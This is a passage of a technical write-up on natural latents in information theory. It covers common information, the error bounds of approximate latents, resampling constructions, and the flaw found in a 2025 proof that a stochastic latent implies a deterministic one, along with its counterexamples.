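The last term is zero exactly when X and Y are independent within every block. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if the Gács-Körner common information equals the mutual information. The title of Gács and Körner's paper, "Common information is far less than mutual information", describes the usual case.

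Gács and Körner's quantity comes from perfect redundancy, whereas Wyner (1975), in *The common information of two dependent random variables*, starts from perfect mediation. His common information is the smallest value of I(X,Y;L) among all latents L that make X and Y conditionally independent. Suppose X and Y are compressed into a common stream and a private stream for each variable, with a total length no greater than the joint entropy. Wyner proved that his common information is the smallest possible rate for the common stream. He also proved that it is the smallest rate of shared random bits that two separate machines need to generate X and Y, one variable each.

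Wyner also found the value for the noisy bit. The best mediator is a hidden fair bit W, and X and Y are separate noisy copies of it, each flipped with probability a. X and Y differ when exactly one of them is flipped, so 2a(1 − a) = 0.1, which gives a = 0.053. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* calculates that W contains 0.873 bits of information about the pair, considerably more than the 0.531 bits of mutual information that it completely explains.

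The excess reappears as redundancy error. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives an identity that holds for any latent and any pair of observables:

I(L;Y|X) + I(L;X|Y) = I(X,Y;L) − I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|L).

When L mediates exactly, the last term is zero. The two redundancy errors then add up to I(X,Y;L) − I(X;Y), so their total is at least the difference between Wyner's common information and the mutual information. For the noisy bit, that difference is 0.342 bits. The hidden bit W attains this minimum, with an error of 0.171 bits for each observable.

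The same identity shows that Wyner's common information equals the mutual information if and only if an exact natural latent exists. If the two are equal, Wyner's best mediator has no redundancy error, so it is an exact natural latent. Conversely, if L is an exact natural latent, every error in the identity is zero, so L is a mediator with I(X,Y;L) = I(X;Y), which is the least any mediator can have. Ahlswede and Körner had already proved that if either of the classical quantities equals the mutual information, the other does too, in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources* (2006, from a 1974 manuscript).

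The table gives all three quantities, in bits, for the examples in this section.

| Pair | Gács-Körner | Mutual information | Wyner | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, independent within each | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 | The block label |
| Two blocks, dependent within one | 0.971 | 1.046 | 1.215 | None |
| Copy that is blank 10% of the time | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | None |
| Copy flipped 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 | None |

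The information theorists disagreed about which quantity should be called common information. According to Ahlswede and Körner, Wyner thought that Gács and Körner had the wrong notion, because theirs depends only on where the joint distribution has zeros, not on how strong the correlation is otherwise. Ahlswede and Körner replied that nothing called common information should exceed the mutual information, as Wyner's quantity usually does. They preferred to call Wyner's quantity "indecomposable entropy", and concluded that it was meaningless to ask for the one right notion, since the answer depends on how the encoders and decoders are connected. A natural latent must satisfy both mediation and redundancy, so exact natural latents exist only where the two notions agree.

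### What noise does to an exact natural latent

Suppose Y starts as a perfect copy of a fair bit X, and one time in a hundred we replace it with an independent fair bit. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* shows that the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, while the Gács-Körner common information falls from 1 bit to 0. The common information vanishes because the mismatched pairs (0,1) and (1,0), which together occur one time in two hundred, join the blocks (0,0) and (1,1) into one. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes the same problem in larger tables, where a few improbable links can join many otherwise separate blocks, each with substantial probability.

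The smallest achievable errors change more gradually. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that a small change in the joint distribution of X and Y can only slightly change which combinations of the three errors are achievable. In the example with one percent replacement, a copy of X still mediates exactly, and its only error is a redundancy error of 0.045 bits.

They also prove that the set of achievable errors, together with all larger ones, is closed. So if a particular pair has no exact natural latent, we can't get arbitrarily close to one by trying ever more elaborate latents. There is some positive number below which the total error can't go. Csirmaz uses an inequality that gives a way to calculate such a floor. For any two extra variables U and V, the total error of every latent is at least

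I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|U) − I(X;Y|V) − I(U;V).

One good choice of U and V therefore gives a lower bound on the total error of every latent. For the noisy bit, let U and V be copies of X and Y, except that 3 percent of the time we set U to 1 and V to 0, whatever X and Y are. The expression then comes to 0.004 bits. This bound is weak, far below the 0.342 bits that Wyner's latent achieves, but it shows that the total error for this pair can't approach zero.

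## Approximate natural latents: when a good one exists and when none does

For a single pair of noisy bits, using a copy of X as the latent gives a total error of 0.469 bits, which is small enough for anyone who can tolerate half a bit. For a long string of such pairs, the copy's error grows with the length. No latent for the whole string can avoid this growth, even though error-correcting codes protect a long message far better than they protect a single bit.

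### Many noisy pairs

Let X be a string of n fair bits, and let Y be a copy in which each bit flips with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If we write the three stochastic errors as entropies and add them, the total is

2H(X|L) + 2H(Y|L) − 3H(X,Y|L) + H(X|Y) + H(Y|X).

The last two terms don't depend on the latent. Suppose first that n = 2, so that X consists of X₁ and X₂, and Y of Y₁ and Y₂. The chain rule gives H(X|L) = H(X₁|L) + H(X₂|X₁,L), and learning Y₁ as well can only reduce the second term. So

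H(X|L) ≥ H(X₁|L) + H(X₂|X₁,Y₁,L),

and H(Y|L) obeys the same inequality with X and Y exchanged. The joint entropy H(X,Y|L) splits exactly into H(X₁,Y₁|L) + H(X₂,Y₂|X₁,Y₁,L), and it is the only term with a minus sign. The total error of L is therefore at least the sum of two other total errors: that of L as a latent for the first pair, and that of the combination (L,X₁,Y₁) as a latent for the second.

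Neither can be lower than t, the smallest total error that any latent achieves for one pair. So the total for two pairs is at least 2t, and repeating the step gives at least nt for n pairs. Using the best single-pair latent for each pair reaches nt, so the minimum is exactly nt. The same argument applies to each of the three errors separately, so a joint latent can't make any of them grow more slowly either.

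The previous section showed that t is between 0.004 and 0.342 bits. A slightly looser version of Wyner's hidden bit lowers the upper bound. When the hidden bit is 0, the pair is (0,0) with probability 0.861, (1,1) with probability 0.039, and each mismatch with probability 0.05. When it is 1, the first two probabilities are swapped. This latent has a mediation error of 0.07 bits and redundancy errors of 0.10 bits each, for a total of 0.27. t is probably not much lower than that. In Harwood and Gillen's numerical searches on two-valued variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. The best deterministic latent for this pair has an error of 0.469 bits, so if that ratio holds here, t is at least about 0.26.

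The error is therefore about 27 bits for a hundred noisy pairs and about 270 bits for a thousand. For any fixed error tolerance, a long enough string of pairs has no natural latent within that tolerance.

X and Y can share a good concept even when the whole system has no good natural latent. Suppose we add k bits that X and Y share exactly. The shared block S has no redundancy error, and someone who cares only about those bits can translate them without loss. But S doesn't explain the correlation in the noisy pairs, so it fails mediation for the whole system. By the same additivity, the best total error is still nt. Whether a natural latent exists therefore depends on which variables we include in X and Y.

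### Error as a share of the common information

The mutual information between X and Y also grows with n. Each pair shares 0.531 bits, so the best total error is about half of the mutual information at every length. With less noise, the error can be large in absolute terms but small relative to the mutual information. If each of 1000 bits flips with probability 0.001, a copy of X has an error of 11.4 bits, which is only about 1 percent of the 989 bits that X and Y share.

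Which figure matters depends on what Alice needs. Suppose her latent is X and Bob's is Y. He gets each of her bits right 999 times in 1000, which is enough if she wants him to recover most of the string. But he gets the entire string right only 37 percent of the time. The translation theorems bound the uncertainty in bits, so a small share guarantees that the translation is mostly right, but not that it is entirely right.

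### A coin flipped in two batches

The standard example of a good approximate natural latent is the unknown bias of a coin or die. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1000 rolls of the same die. They describe the bias, "to reasonable precision", as an approximate deterministic natural latent because either batch is enough to estimate it with high confidence, and the batches are approximately independent given it. We can check how good the approximation is using a coin with a uniform prior over its bias.

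The exact bias mediates perfectly, but its redundancy error doesn't shrink as the batches grow. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* explains why. The second batch doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate and so reduces our uncertainty about the bias by half a bit, however much data we already had. The redundancy error on each side is 0.42 bits for batches of ten flips and 0.50 bits for batches of 1000, and it stays at 0.50 for larger batches.

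The redundancy errors are larger for a six-sided die. It has five independent unknown probabilities, and each contributes half a bit, so each error tends to 2.5 bits.

The information the batches share grows only with the logarithm of their length. Two batches of ten flips share 0.81 bits, slightly less than the bias's total error. Batches of 1000 flips share 3.9 bits, and batches of a million share 8.9. The bias's total error is close to 1 bit at both of these lengths, so it falls from 26 percent of the shared information to 11 percent. Each batch would need about 10⁶¹ flips to bring that down to 1 percent.

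These are stochastic errors. For a deterministic latent, we round the bias by dividing the possible biases into cells and recording only which cell it falls in. A natural unit for cell width is the standard deviation of the bias after one batch, which is 0.016 for 1000 flips of a nearly fair coin. The table gives large-sample approximations, in bits.

| Width of each cell, in standard deviations | Mediation error | Each deterministic redundancy error | Total |
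|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.26 | 1.6 |

Wider cells lower the redundancy errors but raise the mediation error. When cells are ten standard deviations wide, 1000 flips distinguish about ten of them, and one batch picks the right cell 92 percent of the time. That fits the "high confidence" in Wentworth and Lorell's description. But the cell leaves 1.1 of the 3.9 shared bits unexplained, which is a lot if the batches are supposed to be approximately independent given the cell.

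Rounding the pooled frequency of heads from both batches, instead of the bias itself, reduces the best total error slightly, to about 1.25 bits. This is a third of the information shared by two batches of 1000 flips, and a seventh of that shared by two batches of a million. More data therefore slowly reduces the error as a fraction of the shared information, but not the error in bits.

Weak redundancy gives smaller individual errors when there are many batches. If we split the flips into N batches, each weak-redundancy error of the bias tends to ½·log₂(N/(N−1)) as the batches get longer. That is half a bit for two batches, 0.076 bits for ten, and 0.0007 bits for a thousand. But a theorem whose bound adds up all N errors gains little from using more batches, because their sum falls only from 1 bit at N = 2 to 0.72 bits as N grows.

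### A third batch as the latent

The latent can also be a third batch of flips, rather than the bias or a rounding of it. We draw a bias at random from the posterior given both batches, then flip a coin with that bias to make a third batch of the same length. This batch is a noisy record of the bias, so it mediates imperfectly. But the three batches are statistically interchangeable, so the mediation error and the two redundancy errors are all equal. For long batches, each is ½·log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 bits. The total is about 0.62 bits, well below the 1 bit for the exact bias.

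Gaussian variables show why it would be hard to improve on this. Long batches of flips behave much like two Gaussian measurements of one quantity, with a correlation that approaches 1 as the batches grow. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* works out the whole trade-off for Gaussian X and Y with a positive correlation ρ, using a theorem by Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar about relaxed versions of Wyner's common information. Let r be the correlation that remains between X and Y once we know the latent. It runs from 0, where the latent explains everything, to ρ, where it explains nothing. The best latent then has

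- a mediation error of −½·log₂(1−r²), and
- a redundancy error of ½·log₂((1+ρ)/(1+r)) for each observable.

No latent of any kind, Gaussian or otherwise, has a lower total redundancy error at the same mediation error.

At r = 0, the redundancy error is ½·log₂(1+ρ), so it rises towards half a bit as the measurements become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy errors, and the first small increase reduces them the most. At a correlation of 0.8, X and Y share 0.74 bits, and leaving 0.05 bits unexplained cuts each redundancy error from 0.42 to 0.26 bits.

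The total error is the mediation error plus both redundancy errors, and we choose r to minimize it. If ρ is above one half, the minimum is at r = ½. The total there approaches 0.62 bits as ρ approaches 1, which is exactly what the third batch achieves. If ρ is one half or less, the minimum is at r = ρ, so no latent has a lower total error than a constant. For two measurements of one quantity with independent errors, a correlation of one half means that the noise in each varies as much as the quantity. With more noise than that, using a latent to explain the agreement between the measurements adds more redundancy error than it removes in mediation error.

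| Correlation | Information shared, bits | Lowest total error, bits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.21 or less | All of it | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 46% |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.62 | 22% |

Systems with many Gaussian features behave the same way. Any two Gaussian vectors can be rotated into independent pairs of single variables, each with its own correlation, and by additivity we can treat the pairs separately. The latent that minimizes the total error therefore reduces every correlation above one half to one half and ignores the rest. The *Introduction* to the same series of posts calls this common level a "waterline" and predicts that, since correlations usually weaken with distance, two observers who move apart will lose whole features from their shared concepts one at a time instead of the concepts gradually blurring.

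### Hidden variables with a few distinct values

The half-bit floor arises because the bias can take any value in a range, so more data always reveals finer digits. Suppose instead that Alice knows the coin's bias is either 0.4 or 0.6. A batch of 1000 flips then identifies the bias with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of error. The bias still mediates perfectly, and both redundancy errors are negligible, even in the deterministic sense.

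The same thing helps with noisy bits. Suppose X contains 25 separate readings of a hidden fair bit, each wrong one time in ten, and Y contains 25 more. A majority vote in either set almost always recovers the bit, and H(L|X) is below a millionth of a bit. With a million such bits, the redundancy errors total less than 2 bits. The errors still add up across independent parts, as the additivity argument requires, but each part's error falls exponentially with the number of readings.

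Good approximate natural latents therefore exist where the hidden variable has well-separated values and each observable contains many independent signs of which value is present. A flower's species fits that description better than a length or a temperature. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* suggests that the high penalty for near-agreement may be part of the reason minds and other systems use discrete codes, such as symbolic language and the genetic code.

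### Testing for existence by resampling

All these examples began with a known hidden variable. If we have only a joint distribution, we need a way to look for a natural latent and a way to conclude that none exists.

The usual method is based on a process from *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. The process discards one observable, draws a new value for it given all the others, and repeats this with another observable. Any information that survives must be stored in more than one observable. If X is a coin flip and Y is a perfect written record of it, each can be recovered from the other, so the result of the flip lasts forever. If the record is wrong one time in ten, hardly anything about the original flip survives a hundred rounds. Only perfectly redundant information lasts indefinitely, so running the process forever would find exact natural latents and miss approximate ones.

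*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* therefore resamples only once. For each observable Xᵢ, we draw a new copy Xᵢ′ from its distribution given all the other observables. The list of new copies, X′, is the latent. For example, if X₁, X₂ and X₃ are three batches of flips of one coin, we make X₁′ by drawing a bias from its posterior given X₂ and X₃ and flipping a new batch with that bias. We make X₂′ and X₃′ the same way, with a fresh bias for each. If a natural latent exists, every new copy should inherit it from the other observables, while the private noise in each batch is replaced.

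The post proves that X′ can't be much worse than the best latent. If some latent has mediation error ε_med and strong-redundancy errors of at most ε_red, then the strong-redundancy error of X′ is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. The proof needs strong redundancy over at least three observables, and the post leaves the two-observable case open.

For three observables, the chain rule gives a somewhat better bound. Let ε = ε_med + ε_red.

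1. Given any one observable, the other two are nearly independent. I(X₂;X₃|X₁) is at most I(X₂;L|X₁) + I(X₂;X₃|L,X₁). The first term is at most ε_red and the second is at most ε_med, so the sum is at most ε.
2. Now suppose we know X₁ and ask what X₂ and X₃ add about the new copies. X₂′ has the same relationship to X₁ and X₃ as X₂ does, and it ignores X₂ itself. So they add I(X₂;X₃|X₁), which is at most ε, about X₂′. The same is true of X₃′.
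3. X₁′ depends on both X₂ and X₃. Two more uses of the chain rule show that they add at most 3ε about it.
4. The new copies are independent given the observables, so what X₂ and X₃ add about all three is at most the sum, 5ε.

Mediation then follows almost immediately. X₁′ has the same joint distribution with X₂ and X₃ as X₁ does, so it predicts them equally well. Therefore, the dependence between X₁ and the other two that remains after conditioning on X′ is no larger than the redundancy error of X′, and the same holds for each observable. This derivation does not rely on the 2025 proof that Wentworth and Lorell withdrew. That proof resampled a latent from one observable, whereas this construction resamples the observables.

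The post checks the method on 24 noisy measurements of a quantity θ, which has a standard normal distribution. The noise in each measurement has standard deviation 0.5. The code constructs a latent from only the joint distribution of the measurements, and the table compares that latent with θ.

| Error, in bits | θ | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 | 2.131 |
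| Weak redundancy | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

X′ does about as well as θ, even though it uses no information about how the measurements arose. Because X′ has a strong-redundancy error of 2.13 bits, every latent for this system must satisfy 9ε_med + 7ε_red ≥ 2.13. If a latent's two errors are equal, each is at least 0.13 bits. The strong-redundancy error is large partly because the system is divided into 24 parts. If we group the measurements into three sets of eight, the error of θ falls from 2.14 to 0.78 bits.

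We can apply the same test to three long batches of coin flips. The exact bias has a strong-redundancy error of 0.79 bits, because two further batches triple the sample. X′ has an error of 0.77 bits. The 5ε bound then implies that the mediation and redundancy errors of any latent add up to at least 0.15 bits, however long the batches are. In a reply under the post, one of its authors describes ruling out better latents as the method's main use. Someone who already has a candidate latent can check its errors directly.

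### Is there always a largest redund?

Where no natural latent exists, Alice could give up mediation and look for a latent that contains everything X and Y both encode, even if it doesn't explain all their dependence. In the exact case, the block label is such a latent, and every pair of finite observables has one. In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that an approximate version always exists too. They offered $500 for a proof, and another $500 because the result would also settle whether a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does.

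The conjecture uses the stochastic form of redundancy, in which a redund is any variable M for which I(M;Y|X) and I(M;X|Y) are both at most a chosen tolerance ε. The conjecture is that some latent Ω is nearly a function of X and Y, is approximately redundant itself, and contains nearly all the information about X and Y that any redund contains. The error in each of these three conditions must be at most Cε, where C is a small constant that is the same for every distribution.

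This bears on the other question because a stochastic natural latent is an allowed redund, so Ω would contain nearly all of that latent's information about the observables. Since the stochastic latent mediates, Ω would nearly mediate too. Ω would then be an approximate natural latent, and a deterministic one because X and Y together nearly determine it.

A commenter soon argued against the conjecture on the grounds that some shared information may be impossible to separate from private information. In a noisy pair, a copy of X contains the information X and Y share, plus 0.469 bits that aren't in Y. With n independent noisy pairs and ε set to 0.469, each bit of X is an allowed redund on its own, which gives n independent redunds. A largest redund would have to contain most of the information in each of them, so its redundancy error would apparently grow with n while ε stayed the same.

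The commenter pointed out that the argument doesn't rule out an Ω that keeps the shared part of each bit and discards the private part. The commenter thought such an Ω was obviously impossible but didn't prove it. The choice of numbers is also a problem. If C is 3, the conjecture lets Ω miss up to 1.4 bits of each redund. Each redund is a single bit, so even a constant Ω would pass.

Both gaps can be closed. Let q be the probability of a flip and h(q) its entropy, and set ε = h(q). Choose q small enough that C·h(q) is less than the mutual information of one pair. Given Ω, each bit of X has at most C·h(q) bits of uncertainty, so Ω's mediation error for each pair is below that pair's mutual information. But a latent with no redundancy error on a noisy pair has a mediation error equal to the pair's full mutual information. Since the set of achievable errors is closed, Ω must have a redundancy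 error of at least some δ > 0 for each pair. The chain-rule argument for noisy pairs applies to redundancy errors alone, so Ω's total redundancy error is at least nδ. With q fixed, this exceeds any fixed multiple of ε for large enough n.

A later comment gives another counterexample. X is a random string of n bits, and Y is a copy of X, except that with probability ε all of Y is blank. Each bit of X is again an allowed redund. If Ω includes the string even when Y is blank, then with probability ε Y lacks n bits of Ω, which gives an error of about nε bits. If Ω omits the string whenever Y is blank, then Ω reveals whether Y is blank, which can't be determined from X alone. This gives an error of h(ε) bits, which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε when ε is small enough.

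The conjecture is therefore false in its original form, which uses one constant for systems of every size. A weaker form might allow the errors of Ω to grow with the amount of information it contains. The first commenter made a similar suggestion, to judge a redund by the fraction of its information that is shared. Nobody appears to have proved such a version, and in the August 2026 discussion of *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, a question about progress on redunds got no direct answer. These counterexamples don't apply to the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem because it compares two latents for the same whole system, and when n noisy pairs make the best deterministic latent worse, they make the best stochastic one worse too.

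## The 2025 proof that stochastic implies deterministic, and the flaw in it

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever X and Y have a stochastic natural latent to within ε, they also have a deterministic one to within roughly ε. A bound of 2ε or 3ε would have satisfied them, but the bound had to shrink to zero with ε and hold for large errors as well as small ones. The claim would be trivial if the allowed error could grow with the system, because a constant latent would always qualify.

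They wanted the result because each kind of latent had a drawback. The translation theorems for stochastic latents are weaker and need an extra assumption. But a theory restricted to deterministic latents might leave out models that real agents use, such as one whose latent is the exact bias of a coin. If the conjecture is true, the restriction loses little, because a deterministic latent with comparable errors exists wherever a stochastic one does.

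The obvious approach is to round the stochastic latent by grouping values that make similar predictions. One commenter tried this on two single flips of a coin whose bias is either k or 1 − k. When k is close to zero, the bias is a good latent, and when k is close to one half, a constant is better. At about k = 0.08, the largest of the three errors is the same for both, at 0.4 bits. The commenter couldn't find a rounding rule that switched from the bias to a constant at that point.

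### The August 2025 proof

The proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* avoids choosing a rounding rule. It starts from a latent L whose three errors are all at most ε and assumes that every combination of values of X, Y and L has positive probability.

The proof first replaces L with a new latent L′, drawn from the distribution of L given X alone. Given X, L′ is independent of Y, so I(L′;Y|X) is exactly zero. The proof then relies on a lemma from Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) to bound the other redundancy error, I(L′;X|Y), by 9ε.

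The same lemma covers mediation if we rename the variables. The joint distribution after resampling is P(x,y)P(l|x), which equals P(x,l)P(y|x). So drawing a new L from X gives the same joint distribution as keeping L and drawing a new Y from X. If we treat Y as the latent and X and L as the observables, the mediation error I(X;Y|L) becomes a redundancy error, and the lemma bounds its value after resampling by 9ε too.

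L′ may still be noisy. The proof therefore moves to a latent that is at least as good as L′ on every error and is Pareto-optimal, which means that no change can lower one of its errors without raising another. Its first redundancy error is still zero. The proof then assumes that any Pareto-optimal latent minimizes some weighted sum of the errors,

w₁·I(L;Y|X) + w₂·I(L;X|Y) + w₃·I(X;Y|L).

At a minimum, a small change in P(l|x,y) has no first-order effect on this sum. Differentiating gives a condition that holds for every value l that can occur with x and y:

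w₁·log[P(l|x,y)/P(l|x)] + w₂·log[P(l|x,y)/P(l|y)] + w₃·log[P(x,y|l)/(P(x|l)P(y|l))] = c(x,y),

where c(x,y) is the same for every l. The first term vanishes because P(l|x,y) = P(l|x). Now take two values of the latent, l and m, that can both occur with x. Subtracting one condition from the other and simplifying leaves

w₂·log[P(x|l)/P(x|m)] = (w₂ + w₃)·log[P(y|l)/P(y|m)].

The left side doesn't involve y, and every y can occur with this x, so the ratio P(y|l)/P(y|m) must be the same for every y. Since both distributions sum to 1, the ratio is 1, and l and m give Y the same distribution. Merging l and m therefore doesn't increase any of the errors.

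After all such merges, each value of X is compatible with only one value of the merged latent, N. N is therefore a function of X, so H(N|X) = 0. The other deterministic redundancy error, H(N|Y), then equals I(N;X|Y), which is at most 9ε. The mediation error is also at most 9ε.

A reader illustrated the theorem with a temperature that affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature. An author replied that the proof would draw a new temperature given the state of the mirror, improve the resulting latent to a Pareto optimum, and then merge values. The final latent would probably record only whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. Another commenter noted that this works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures as the fog.

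### The flaw in the resampling lemma

The lemma's proof begins by scaling down the errors. It constructs a latent that equals L with probability p and otherwise takes an extra value that carries no information. This multiplies every error by p, before and after resampling, so the ratios between them stay the same. Any counterexample to the lemma could therefore be scaled down to one with arbitrarily small errors, so it is enough to prove the lemma for small errors.

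For small errors, the proof replaces each KL divergence with twice the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P − √Q)². This is a squared Euclidean distance, so the triangle inequality applies to its square root. The proof gets from P(L|X) to P(L′|Y) in three steps, passing through P(L|X,Y) and then P(L|Y). Each step has an average length of at most √(ε/2), so the total distance is at most three times that, and squaring it gives the factor of 9.

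Jeremy Gillen was uneasy about the scaling step early on, writing in a comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that it "feels like magic". He and Alfred Harwood later worked through the proof, hoping to tighten its bound, and they recall finding the flaw after about 20 hours. They reported it in October 2025.

The Hellinger approximation is valid only when Q/P is close to 1 for every outcome. Scaling down the errors shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so it leaves this ratio unchanged. Suppose P gives some outcome a small probability z, while Q gives it z/10,000. The KL divergence is then about 8.2z nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), and twice the squared Hellinger distance is about 1.96z nats. Both go to zero with z, but the KL divergence remains about four times as large. With more extreme ratios between P and Q, this multiple grows without limit.

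Wentworth and Lorell first objected that the neglected term is multiplied by a probability that also goes to zero, but the terms they kept go to zero just as fast. After checking the code and the algebra, they agreed that the approximation fails, and gave a probability of more than 80 percent that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw" for a large part of their theory.

### Counterexamples to the lemma

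Gillen and Harwood also posted a direct counterexample, in which the new redundancy error is more than 10 times the larger of the two old ones. Wentworth and Lorell had expected the true factor to be about 4, based on their published search. They had seen cases like the counterexample in their searches, with almost all the probability on one outcome, but had dismissed them as numerical error. Gillen suspected numerical error too, and spent a full day looking for it before he and Harwood confirmed the result with higher-precision arithmetic.

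Wentworth and Lorell then helped strengthen the counterexample into a family with two parameters, c and r. As c goes to zero, the ratio of the new error to the sum of the two old ones tends to 5(r+1)/11. Since r can be arbitrarily large, no constant can replace the 9. The following joint probabilities give that limit.

| | X = 0, Y = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0 | X = 0, Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
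| **L = 0** | about 1/2 | 1/4 | 10rc | c |
| **L = 1** | c | 1/4 | 10c | c |

The problem arises in the rare case where X = 1 and Y = 0. L is nearly always 0 in this case, but given X = 1 alone, L is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Resampling from X therefore sets L′ to 1 half the time, even though the probability that L′ = 1 given Y = 0 is very small. The KL divergence includes the negative logarithm of that probability, which grows without limit as c shrinks. The original latent L has the same problem only one time in r + 1.

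This L is far from a natural latent, because X and Y nearly always match when L = 0, so its mediation error is 0.69 bits. The family refutes the lemma as stated, but the main proof needed the lemma only for latents that also mediate. Gillen and Harwood also had an example for that case, in which the new error was 9.77 times the largest of the three old errors, or 3.39 times their sum.

An example with three alarms shows that no constant works in this case either. Let X and Y record whether two of the alarms go off, and let L record whether the third, hidden one does. Each alarm goes off alone with probability A, all three go off together with probability A, and otherwise none does. If X's alarm goes off, it is equally likely to be alone or with the other two, and checking Y settles which. This 1 bit of uncertainty arises with probability 2A. The three alarms are interchangeable, so each of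 L's errors is about 2A bits.

Suppose we now resample L from X to get L′. When X goes off, L′ equals 1 with probability ½ whether or not Y went off, so X and L′ can go off together without Y. For small A, the other redundancy error and the mediation error both rise to about A·(½·log₂(1/A) − 0.53) bits. The ratio of the new errors to the old ones grows without limit as A shrinks, but so slowly that it passes 9 only when A is below about 7 × 10⁻¹². An ordinary numerical search could easily miss it. The lemma requires every combination to have positive probability, and some combinations in this example are impossible. Giving them tiny positive probabilities barely changes the errors.

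The conjecture itself holds in this example. Let N record whether X and Y both went off. H(N|X) and H(N|Y) are 2A bits each, and the mediation error is negligible. N therefore has a total error of about 4A bits, compared with 6A for L, even though resampling L gives a much worse latent.

### A gap in the Pareto argument

Gillen and Harwood objected only to the lemma, but the Pareto argument also has a gap. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y and L be copies of X, each independently flipped with probability 0.1. Then I(L;Y|X) is zero and L's other two errors are 0.211 bits each. If the Pareto argument were valid, some function of X would have errors no larger than these. Since X is a single bit, its only functions, apart from relabelling, are a copy and a constant. The copy has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits and the constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, both larger than L's errors.

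The flaw is in the step that turns Pareto optimality into a weighted sum. If I(L;Y|X) is exactly zero, a small change to the latent raises it only in proportion to the square of the change, while the same change can lower the other errors in direct proportion. A small enough change then reduces the weighted sum, however large w₁ is. So a Pareto-optimal latent may minimize the sum only when w₂ and w₃ are both zero, and the first-order condition then gives no information about which values to merge. A comment on *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* gives a similar example, with a latent that copies X part of the time and is otherwise blank.

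Fixing the lemma alone would therefore not have fixed the proof. This example doesn't refute the conjecture either, because the conjecture allows the deterministic latent's error to be larger by a constant factor, and the copy's total error is only 1.11 times that of L.

### The chaining inequality

Within days of learning of the flaw, Wentworth and Lorell proved a weaker result about the two redundancy conditions, with some help from a language model. It compares the original joint distribution P(x,y,l) with three others. All of them keep P(x,y) and change only how the latent depends on the observables:

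- Q uses P(l|x), so the latent depends only on X.
- S uses P(l|y), so the latent depends only on Y.
- R uses the average of P(l|x) over the values of X that can occur with y, which amounts to imposing the first condition and then the second.

D(P‖Q) and D(P‖S) are the two redundancy errors, I(L;Y|X) and I(L;X|Y). The chaining inequality is

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

Under both S and R, the latent depends on the observables only through y, and S has the same joint distribution of y and l as P. Therefore D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). Averaging over x for each y turns P into S and Q into R. Averaging two distributions in the same way can't increase the KL divergence between them, so D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q), and the inequality follows.

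This bounds the total effect of imposing both conditions, but the failed lemma needed a bound on D(Q‖R), the redundancy error of the resampled latent. D(P‖R) weights each outcome by its probability under P, while D(Q‖R) uses its probability under Q. In the table above, the outcome X = 1, Y = 0, L = 1 is about (r+1)/2 times as probable under Q as under P, so a large logarithm that hardly affects the first divergence can dominate the second.

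Wentworth and Lorell had hoped that the inequality would extend to any set of diagrams. Lorell soon found numerical counterexamples to the most general version, but the version for one redundancy condition and mediation still looked promising.

### Resampling under Jensen-Shannon divergence

The counterexamples also made Wentworth and Lorell reconsider how to measure errors. One idea was to sum over the latent and compare only the predictions about X and Y. A commenter asked whether this made the redundancy conditions trivial. It does, because drawing the latent from X alone doesn't change the distribution of X and Y, so every latent would satisfy those conditions.

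On 31 October 2025, Lorell proved that resampling approximately preserves all three conditions under a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compare distributions U and V, we first take their average, M = (U + V)/2. Then

JS(U,V) = ½·D(U‖M) + ½·D(V‖M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between U and V is the mutual information between a fair coin flip and an outcome drawn from U or V depending on the flip, so it is at most 1 bit. Its square root satisfies the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not.

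Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε_med be the Jensen-Shannon versions of the two redundancy errors and the mediation error. After resampling from X, the first redundancy error is zero. The second is JS(Q,R), and we can bound it by going from Q to P, from P to S, and from S to R. The first two distances are √ε₁ and √ε₂. The last is at most √ε₁, again because averaging can't increase the divergence. So

new second redundancy error ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)²,

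and a similar route gives

new mediation error ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)².

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (2√a + √b)² is at most 5(a + b), so each new error is at most 5 times the sum of the three old ones. The argument for redundancy is the same as in the August lemma, except that the triangle inequality now applies to the error measure itself, so Lorell could drop both the scaling step and the approximation.

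In the alarm example, each of L's Jensen-Shannon errors is about 0.62A bits for small A, and resampling lowers the two that remain to about 0.53A. But it raises the corresponding KL errors by a factor with no upper limit. The measures differ because a rare outcome can't add more than its own probability to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, however improbable the other distribution makes it.

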